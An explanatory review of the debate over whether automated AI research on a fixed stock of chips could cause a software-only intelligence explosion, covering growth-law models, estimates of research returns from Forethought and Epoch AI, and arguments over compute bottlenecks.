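# The disagreements behind the software-only intelligence explosion debate

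## What the two sides are arguing about

A software-only intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including the design of a neural network, the method and data used to train it, the code, and the tools built around a finished model. Better software gets more capability out of the same chips, or the same capability with less computing. Today, human researchers find these improvements with growing help from AI. The debate is about what happens once AI systems can do all of that work themselves.

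The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He didn't specify which part of the machines would improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, separates several possible feedback loops, of which the one in software is the classic case. The software loop gets most of the attention because it could run quickly. A company can start using a better program almost at once, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

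### The feedback loop

Suppose an AI company has a system that can do every task in AI research at least as well as its human staff. The company runs many copies of the system on the chips it already owns, and the copies look for better software. When they find it, the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones. Those copies do more research, and the cycle repeats.

The first effect would probably be a large increase in the amount of research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size by division. OpenAI alone has the chips to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and in one test of AI research tasks the models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-days of work per day, give or take a factor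 of ten. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a first generation that needs thousands of seconds of machine thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

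After a jump, progress might run five times faster than before and then hold that pace or slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue, against Good, that full automation of research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find or the loop may run short of something that AI labour cannot supply. Chan and colleagues list possible bottlenecks: research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run takes months however many researchers there are.

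Forethought uses a toy model to isolate the first of these problems, that ideas get harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

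If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, the pair finishes in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Research gets harder in both versions, but doublings speed up if the number of papers needed rises by less than a factor of two each time and slow down if it rises by more, because the workforce doubles each time.

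### The growth law and its threshold

Economists have a standard equation for this race, from Charles Jones's work of the 1990s on economic growth. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for research effort. The speed at which software improves is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. If it is below 1, they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage by which software improves per unit of time:

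(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed team and any β above zero, this rate falls as A rises. E has to keep growing to offset this, and for most of history that meant hiring more people.

Full automation changes where E comes from. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to software quality: E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the chips. Putting kA in place of E gives

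(dA/dt)/A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is exact when λ is 1. Otherwise, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort when both are steady. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from the record of human research, without waiting for an AI system to automate the field. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

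The table shows three values of r, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes one month. The first row is Forethought's example, and the others follow from the same formula.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 46 times better, and slowing |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 4,000 times better, at a constant rate |
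| 1.3 | 30, 26, 22, 19, 16 | no answer: the formula reaches infinity at about day 206 |

Small differences in r therefore matter a great deal near the threshold. The pace also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, an r of 1.3 would shorten each doubling by only 8 percent, rather than the 15 percent in the table.

The argument depends heavily on the step E = kA, which is easier to defend for some kinds of progress than for others. When new software lets an existing system run on less compute, the same chips can run proportionally more copies, and the step is sound. When it makes training more efficient, the company gets a more capable system rather than more copies, and the step requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number rises in proportion and call the assumption "potentially questionable".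 It could err in either direction, since many mediocre researchers may never replace one brilliant one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes further and says that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and leaves the growth of intelligence itself still to be modelled.

The equation also has no term for experiments or data. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by splitting the loop into links: the effect of better software on AI capability, and the effect of greater capability on research output. The loop's strength is the product of the links' strengths, so one link weakened by, for example, a shortage of computing power for experiments can hold back the whole loop. Much of the dispute is over how weak these links are.

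### Three meanings of "explosion"

People in this debate use "software-only intelligence explosion" to mean at least three different outcomes, and some of their disagreements shrink once those meanings are distinguished.

The loosest definition of an intelligence explosion requires only that years of progress happen in a shorter time. Chan and colleagues use the term when advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Others also count several years of progress within one year.

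The second meaning is **self-sustaining acceleration**. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the point where AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. In the simple model, this happens when r is above 1. Eventually r must fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits, but a burst of acceleration that ends early would still count while it lasted.

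The third is the mathematical claim that capability goes to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case, while Chan and colleagues use the term for a very different claim.

In the first row of the table, r is 0.7 and progress fizzles, but software still doubles about five and a half times in the first year. Forethought puts the current pace at roughly one doubling every six months, so that is nearly three years of software progress in one. A sceptic and a believer could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it was an explosion. The sceptic could say it wasn't, because the loop was losing strength from the start, and the believer could say it was, because nearly three years of progress had fitted into one. (Forethought itself compares the fizzle with today's total progress, including the gains from more and better chips,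 and finds the two roughly similar.) Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion in their sense. In the weaker sense, several years of progress in one, a big enough jump at the moment of automation could be sufficient.

Mixing up the second and third meanings causes a different muddle. In the growth law above, any r over 1 leads to infinity at a definite date. Since nothing real becomes infinite, it's tempting to dismiss the acceleration along with the infinity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects the literal infinity; the usual view is that the model fits for a while and then breaks down. He also shows how the two come apart. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop has steps: someone, or some system, must design the next model, train it and put it to work. If one turn of the loop can never take less than, say, a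 month, then only a finite number of turns fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Infinity is then impossible. Growth can still outrun every exponential curve. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but his other values of r aren't comparable with those in the table.)

The strongest claim has the fewest defenders, and refuting it settles little. Most of the exchanges are about whether acceleration would sustain itself, and underlying them is a second argument about how much progress would occur before the acceleration stopped.

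### The participants

Forethought has made the most detailed case that an explosion is plausible, mainly through Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden. Davidson and Eth think it is "at least decently likely" if chips stay fixed and nobody intervenes to slow progress, though they say that no one can be confident either way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more aggressive. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI first automates the coding in AI research, then the research itself, with very large speed-ups at each stage. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also thinks a rapid software-only explosion is likely, but his best guess is slower than that scenario.

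The doubters include Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. His *State of play of AI progress* calls it "very unlikely" that AI will raise the speed of AI progress from 2 times to 100 times within a few years. His later essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI systems are already improving AI systems, but he expects friction at every step of the loop and a trend that in hindsight will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who set out their argument at the research group Epoch AI, expect larger effects from AI doing ordinary work across the economy than from automated research. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, questioned whether the measured trends of 2026 showed an explosion.

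Several people fit neither camp. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the existing data and models are too poor to settle the matter and wants experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether scarce computing power would block the loop and found that the answer depends on whether one assumes that experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. The data suggest that the loop stalls under that assumption, but it may continue otherwise.

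These people also often write together. Whitfill has published with Ho on the returns to research. Whitfill, Wu and Basil Halperin are among the economists who wrote with Cunningham, and Halperin has modelled explosive growth with Davidson and Houlden. Davidson and Eth are co-authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues, which acknowledges comments from Ho, Wu and Greenblatt and describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. The "two sides" are closer to a group of people who share one model but assign a range of probabilities to a software-only intelligence explosion. They disagree about which of the model's numbers to believe and what it leaves out.

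### The points of disagreement

Nine separate disputes sit inside the larger one.

1. **Returns to research.** Davidson and Eth read the historical record as favouring an r above 1. Ho and Whitfill get central estimates above 1 as well, but with wide uncertainty and much less trust in the data.
2. **The need for compute.** AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast they can go.
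3. **Small experiments.** Cheap tests on small models would ease that shortage, provided the results hold for large ones.
4. **Research taste.** Good judgement about which experiments to run would also save compute. Lambert and Greenblatt disagree about how soon AI will have it.
5. **Spending on AI researchers.** Paying for more AI research buys more progress up to a point, and it matters where that point lies.
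6. **Ceilings on efficiency.** Even a strong loop stops when the software has taken all it can from the chips. That limit could be a factor of ten away, or many factors of ten.
7. **Real-world data.** A system that improves inside a laboratory may get better at AI research and at little else.
8. **Broad deployment.** Erdil and Barnett think automation of the wider economy will matter more than automation of research.
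9. **The feedback in 2026.** AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so economists can try to calculate whether the loop has passed the threshold, and how quickly it is gaining strength.

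## Eth and Davidson's estimate of research returns and Epoch's reply

The existing estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are based on research done by humans. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. A software-only intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1.

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists made the best-known comparison of this kind in 2020, looking at other fields. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development kept its pace only because research labour grew substantially, which means that ideas got harder to find.

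That only shows that β is above zero. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because r can still be well above 1, as seems to be the case for hardware. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures are probably too high, because they include gains that came from larger factories and more practised workers rather than from research.

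### The method

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out the methods behind most of the estimates for AI. Erdil expects more from broad automation than from automated research, so the methods aren't specific to either side of the debate. The simplest divides the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input.

Eth and Davidson's crudest estimate in the Forethought report starts from a survey of algorithms of all kinds, not only those in AI. The survey found that the median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Between 1970 and 2014, American programming jobs grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt". Their caution is warranted because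 the number of American programmers is a poor guide to how many people were trying to improve algorithms.

The division is exact only when output and input both grow at steady rates. Otherwise researchers have to estimate λ and β separately, which takes at least four measurements of software quality, and more if the measurements are noisy. Erdil and colleagues therefore add randomness to the growth law and fit it to the data. They find that the choice of random process substantially changes the estimates of r.

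They also report a more basic problem. A useful measure of research effort should at least explain the record better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0), but often no available measure does. The data are too thin to reveal the effect of research, so this result doesn't mean research is useless. An estimate of r from such data depends heavily on the form of the equation and the researcher's prior assumptions.

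### The range Eth and Davidson reached

Eth and Davidson's main evidence comes from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. To measure research input, Erdil and colleagues had counted the distinct authors in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers, who published on both computer vision and deep learning. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4.

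Forethought lists four more estimates from the same group:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical formulas) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give these less weight because the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data rather than computing power, and they consider the other three fields to be outside deep learning. The second reason only partly justifies discounting chess, since Stockfish, the chess program in the study, made a conspicuous jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Chess, which gives the lowest r, also has a much better record of output than the AI subfields, because ratings track the strength of each version.

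Eth and Davidson then correct r upward twice. The efficiency figures mostly exclude post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps. Counting these might double r. The figures also exclude software that lets a system do something new rather than do the same thing with less computing power, and Eth and Davidson think including it could plausibly double r again. Their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4. They later lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers could run fewer experiments with a fixed stock of chips.

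The estimate depends as much on the corrections as on the data. The first correction rests partly on an "informal estimate" by Anthropic, given without reasoning, that post-training improvements are equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the gain from better training algorithms. The correction also adds post-training progress to the research output without adding any effort to the input. This is right only if the effort behind post-training grew no faster than the effort already counted, which seems doubtful for a field that barely existed a few years earlier.

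The final range of 0.5 to 2 is also less favourable to an explosion than the earlier figures, because its midpoint, measured in ratios, is 1.

### Ho and Whitfill's reassessment

In November 2025 Ho and Whitfill published new estimates at Epoch AI for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the value for language models is the highest. For language models, the calculation assigns 90 percent of the probability to values from 1.069 to 3.212 (the 90 percent credible interval), all of them above 1. Chan and colleagues give the other two intervals as 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, without naming the fields. If they follow Ho and Whitfill's order, the first is for computer vision and the second for reinforcement learning.

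These numbers look more favorable to Eth and Davidson's case than Eth and Davidson's own final range does. But Ho and Whitfill don't trust the numbers much, and they spend most of the article explaining why.

They begin with the input, research effort, which they measured by the number of published papers, on the grounds that more productive researchers publish more. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, which is what the earlier image recognition estimate used.) But a paper count is weak evidence about the people who build and train models. It also misses **spillovers**, the ideas that one field takes from another. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, and these drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work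 out, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped a language model.

Bloom and his co-authors had run into the same difficulty. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light but couldn't construct a research series that covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

The effect on r depends on how fast the missing effort grew. A young field usually grows faster than the older fields around it, since it starts from almost nothing. Counting only the young field therefore overstates how fast effort grew, which makes the estimate of r too low. Ho and Whitfill think this may be true of language models.

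The output data are no better. For each of the three subfields, they had only an average rate of progress rather than yearly measurements, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have changed that rate. Because they had only one growth rate to fit in each subfield, they also needed Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior assumptions about λ and β. They chose fairly weak assumptions, but a single growth rate provides little evidence to correct them.

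### A second measure, from inside OpenAI

To avoid relying on papers, Ho and Whitfill also tried treating research input as a blend of staff and computing power at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year (a continuously compounded rate of 1.3) and staff grew 2.3-fold (0.85). Software efficiency grew threefold (1.1).

The blend needs weights. In a competitive market, an input's weight should roughly match its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing a share of 59 percent. With adjustments for equity pay and for staff who don't do research, Ho and Whitfill get about 75 percent, and they settle on 67. The estimate is then

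r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Raising the weight from 59 to 75 percent only lowers r from 0.99 to 0.93. The choice of input matters much more. The same threefold yearly improvement in language models gives an r of about 1.9 if the input is the number of papers and 0.96 if it is OpenAI's staff and chips.

Spillovers affect this measure too, since OpenAI builds on research by academics it doesn't employ. Staff and chips have probably both grown more slowly in universities than at the leading companies, so a broader count would raise r above 0.96. But Ho and Whitfill note that outside ideas may be of little use if they fail at the scale on which the companies work, in which case the narrow count is more accurate.

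Neither version of r directly shows what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. In the OpenAI calculation, much of the growth in input comes from increased computing power, but a software-only explosion would have to happen without that increase.

### How fast software improves

Whichever input is used, r also depends on the rate of software progress. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Ho, and means that training a model of the same capability takes a third as much computing power each year. With updated data, the estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

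In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho collected competing estimates. Whitfill and two co-authors also got 3 times a year. In a 2025 study, Ho and others got 6 times a year with their main method and 20 times with another. Aaron Scher, working separately, found a median of 16 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is now 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He warns that this guess could easily change.

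Part of the spread comes from the methods. One approach compares the training compute of models that reached the same capability at different dates. With few models to compare, the estimate can be far off. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

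The other approach, which Ho's 2024 study used, fits a statistical model to many systems at once. The study assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study found, or substantially faster. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The effect on r is smaller than the spread suggests because r compares compound growth rates. The table uses OpenAI's staff and computing growth as the input throughout and changes only the rate of software progress.

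| Software progress per year | Basis | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 0.6 |
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 study | 0.96 |
| 4 times | Forethought's doubling every six months | 1.2 |
| 6 times | Main result of the 2025 study | 1.6 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 50 times | High end of Ho's range | 3.4 |

Ho writes that replacing 3 with 10 should raise the estimates of r "several-fold", but by this simple division they slightly more than double. That still moves the OpenAI estimate from just under the threshold to well above it. He adds that software progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training, in which case the faster rate wouldn't apply to the earlier years in the data.

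### The seventeen-month example

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. In the growth law, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β), which is A^0.39 with these values. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

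For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of today's pace. The next ones take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. A tenfold increase in the growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to 9:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The example leaves out the jump that might come when millions of AI researchers start work. If the first doubling took one month, as in Forethought's illustration, the same nine doublings would take less than four months.

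The table below shows how much the result depends on λ and β. The first row is Chan and colleagues' case, and the others use the same formula and 4.5-month start.

| r | λ | β | Time for nine doublings | Pace by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 25 months | 3.4 times as fast |
| 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 36 months | 1.3 times as fast |
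| 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 45 months | 0.8 times as fast |

The last row uses the value of r implied by OpenAI's staff and chips. Progress slows a little with each doubling and never becomes ten times faster, but software still improves about 500-fold in under four years.

The third row is above the threshold, but for several years it resembles the fourth row much more than the first. A tenfold speed-up would take about twelve years and 83 doublings, which may be far more than the chips allow. Predicting a fast explosion would therefore require finding that r is well above 1, not just above it.

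The second row halves both λ and β, which leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up takes 32 months instead of 17. This is a problem because Ho and Whitfill trust the value of λ least. They call values above 1 unrealistic and say that the data can't determine λ and β individually, though the ratio may still be usable. Because the 17-month figure depends on more than the ratio, it is best read as an illustration of the formula.

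### Errors in both directions

Some errors probably make the estimates of r too high. The most serious arises because chips and software improved together throughout the period the data cover. Chan and colleagues point out that some gains attributed to better software may have needed the growing supply of computing power, either for experiments or because certain improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho says he knows of no model of the explosion that explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. The models may therefore attribute to research some progress that came from more computing power. Developers also tune their systems to do well on benchmarks, which makes measured progress faster than real progress, though this error is smaller.

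Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out at least part of the gains from post-training and scaffolding. They may also undervalue smarter systems, if a rise in capability adds more to research than the equation allows. But according to Whitfill and Ho, intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r again if output is measured as intelligence rather than efficiency.

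Some problems bias the estimates in a direction nobody knows. One is that the estimates for AI measure the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop works most directly through the compute needed to run one. Forethought argues that the two move together. OpenAI's findings in image recognition support this, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. But they cover only one field, and the data on running efficiency end in 2017.

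Another problem is that economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort by thousands within months. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that an enormous workforce would make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve. This version is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate.

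Ho has weighed the two largest corrections. Software progress was faster than he had assumed, which makes an explosion more likely, but the hidden contribution of larger training runs makes it less likely. He concluded that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. The historical record can't show whether he weighed the corrections correctly, because all of the AI estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing.

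## Whether a fixed stock of chips would stall research: Epoch, Davidson, and Whitfill and Wu

If a company automated its research without buying more chips, it could gain millions of researchers but no extra computing capacity for their experiments. Most of them might soon be waiting for chips to become available.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this objection in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software-only explosion might be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and that extra thought can only partly make up for a lack of data. Among the kinds of software they compared, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments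 matter, though they concede it can't show how far thinking could replace experiments.

They also point to past automation. Software libraries and coding assistants have taken over much of the programming in research, and machines have taken over some of the physical work, yet science hasn't sped up dramatically. This is what one would expect if the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. The evidence is indirect, because it concerns how research tasks depend on one another rather than the need for experiments.

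Erdil and Barnett used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If the value for AI research is that low, Erdil and Barnett argue, the loop would die out before software efficiency had improved tenfold. They knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, and they allowed that AI might be unusual.

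### The formula behind the objection

Two inputs can combine in very different ways. At one extreme, an hour of thought can always replace some fixed amount of computing, so a company can do without either. At the other, every experiment needs one researcher and one chip, and a second researcher adds nothing without a second chip. Economists cover the cases in between with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

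Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute is α (alpha). At today's mix of inputs, 1 percent more compute raises the pace by α percent. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

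When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The sum then approaches the compute term alone, so a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research.

With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 and a fixed stock of chips, ten times the labour makes L^ρ equal to 10^−0.2, or 0.63. Compute's term stays at 1, so the average of the two is 0.815, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace 2.8 times today's. With a thousand times the labour, L^ρ is 0.25 and the pace is about 10 times today's. With unlimited labour, L^ρ is zero and the pace is 0.5^−5, or 32 times today's. The table compares four values of ρ with equal weights.

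| Labour, compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

The last column is the borderline case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Labour always helps there, but with diminishing returns.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. In the growth law, Y replaces research effort, and on a fixed stock of chips only labour grows as software improves. With equal weights, a 1 percent improvement in software adds 1 percent to labour but at first only 0.5 percent to Y. If ρ is −0.2, the gain in Y falls to 0.39 percent after labour has grown tenfold and to 0.2 percent after it has grown a thousandfold. For progress to keep accelerating, r must therefore be above 2 at the start, above 2.6 after the tenfold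 increase and above 5 after the thousandfold increase.

The same calculation is one way to derive Erdil and Barnett's claim about a tenfold improvement. At a ρ of −0.4, acceleration stops once labour has grown by a factor of (r − 1)^2.5, which is less than 10 for any r up to 3.5. All of this assumes that the number of experiments depends only on the number of chips.

### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). He calls it the best objection to a software-only explosion but gives seven reasons why he doesn't find it convincing.

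He begins by arguing that economists find ρ hard to measure. He has heard of estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's pace. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't favour either side, because the real curve could flatten sooner than the formula predicts as easily as later.

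Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this happens because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't use them well at first, but it can reorganise. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems right for changes that need only planning. But new methods that have to be tested on models also need the scarce chips, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run.

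Davidson also gives a toy example in which infinitely many AI researchers replace an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He credits the example to Ryan Greenblatt and says it wouldn't be feasible in practice. With a fixed stock of chips it wouldn't work even in principle, because the researchers also run on those chips, and doing the arithmetic in their heads would take far more computing than running the network.

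The economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while an explosion would bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is right, it counts heavily against the manufacturing figure, because with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labour raises the pace only 5.7-fold. With a ρ of −0.2, a sixfold gain is possible, but the number of workers would have to increase a hundredfold to produce the same gain.

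Davidson also disputes that the scarce input is fixed. He argues that researchers need experiments rather than chips, and that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments can then grow along with research labor. This is his most important reply, because the predicted ceiling on progress depends on the scarce input being fixed.

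A sceptic can respond that only "near-frontier" experiments count, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. If such an experiment uses 1 percent of the largest run's compute, and the stock of chips and the size of the largest run stay fixed, the number of experiments doesn't change. More efficient software makes the largest model more capable, but a near-frontier experiment still uses the same amount of compute.

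Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from much smaller experiments. He also argues that if the sceptic's response were right, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, yet software progress didn't slow.

That historical argument has two weaknesses. In the online discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that a single company could have kept its number of near-frontier experiments constant by expanding its experiments along with its training runs. Davidson thought companies had expanded training runs faster but wasn't confident. He also guessed that, after allowing for duplicated work and a fall in average quality, research labour had grown only about tenfold in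 the decade. With a ρ of −0.4, an increase of that size makes experiments scarcer but still leaves extra labour useful, which he found "roughly realistic". A tenfold increase can't rule out a bottleneck that would appear after a thousandfold one.

Another reply infers ρ from the maximum speed-up that more researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of 10, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up by less than a factor of 30. They could choose and design experiments better, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. Few of these savings have an equivalent in a washing machine factory. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

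Choosing experiments better would save compute, but Davidson also gives the sceptic's reply that once a company runs its experiments as well as it can, ideas keep getting harder to find and progress slows. The values of ρ he derives from ceilings also depend on the equal weights. If compute has two thirds of the weight, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 8 rather than 32, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could also accept a low ceiling.

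Finally, Davidson points out that there are several ways to improve AI, and some need few large experiments. Researchers might improve the scaffolding around a model or have models generate better training data. A shortage of chips would stop the explosion only if it blocked every method. This is a fair criticism of a formula with a single ρ, but the remaining methods would also have to be able to improve AI a great deal, and Davidson doesn't estimate how much any of them could.

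Even with the shortage of chips, Davidson puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective compute in under a year without new hardware. He expects the shortage to matter only in the later stages, because within his range for ρ the curves stay fairly close together until labour has grown by several factors of ten. In the table, though, when labour has grown a thousandfold, the pace is already three times as high with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2.

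### Greenblatt's objection to the formula

Under the CES function, a shortage of labour should cap progress just as a shortage of chips does. In the same online discussion, Greenblatt argued that history contradicts this. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the thirteen years since AlexNet, the image recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom, while labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were well below zero, labour should have become the bottleneck, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but Greenblatt saw no sign of that.

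He also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that it would progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd for the gains from better labour to stop at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson said a defender of the formula could answer that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. But he found this implausible, because extra compute would probably still help the slow company.

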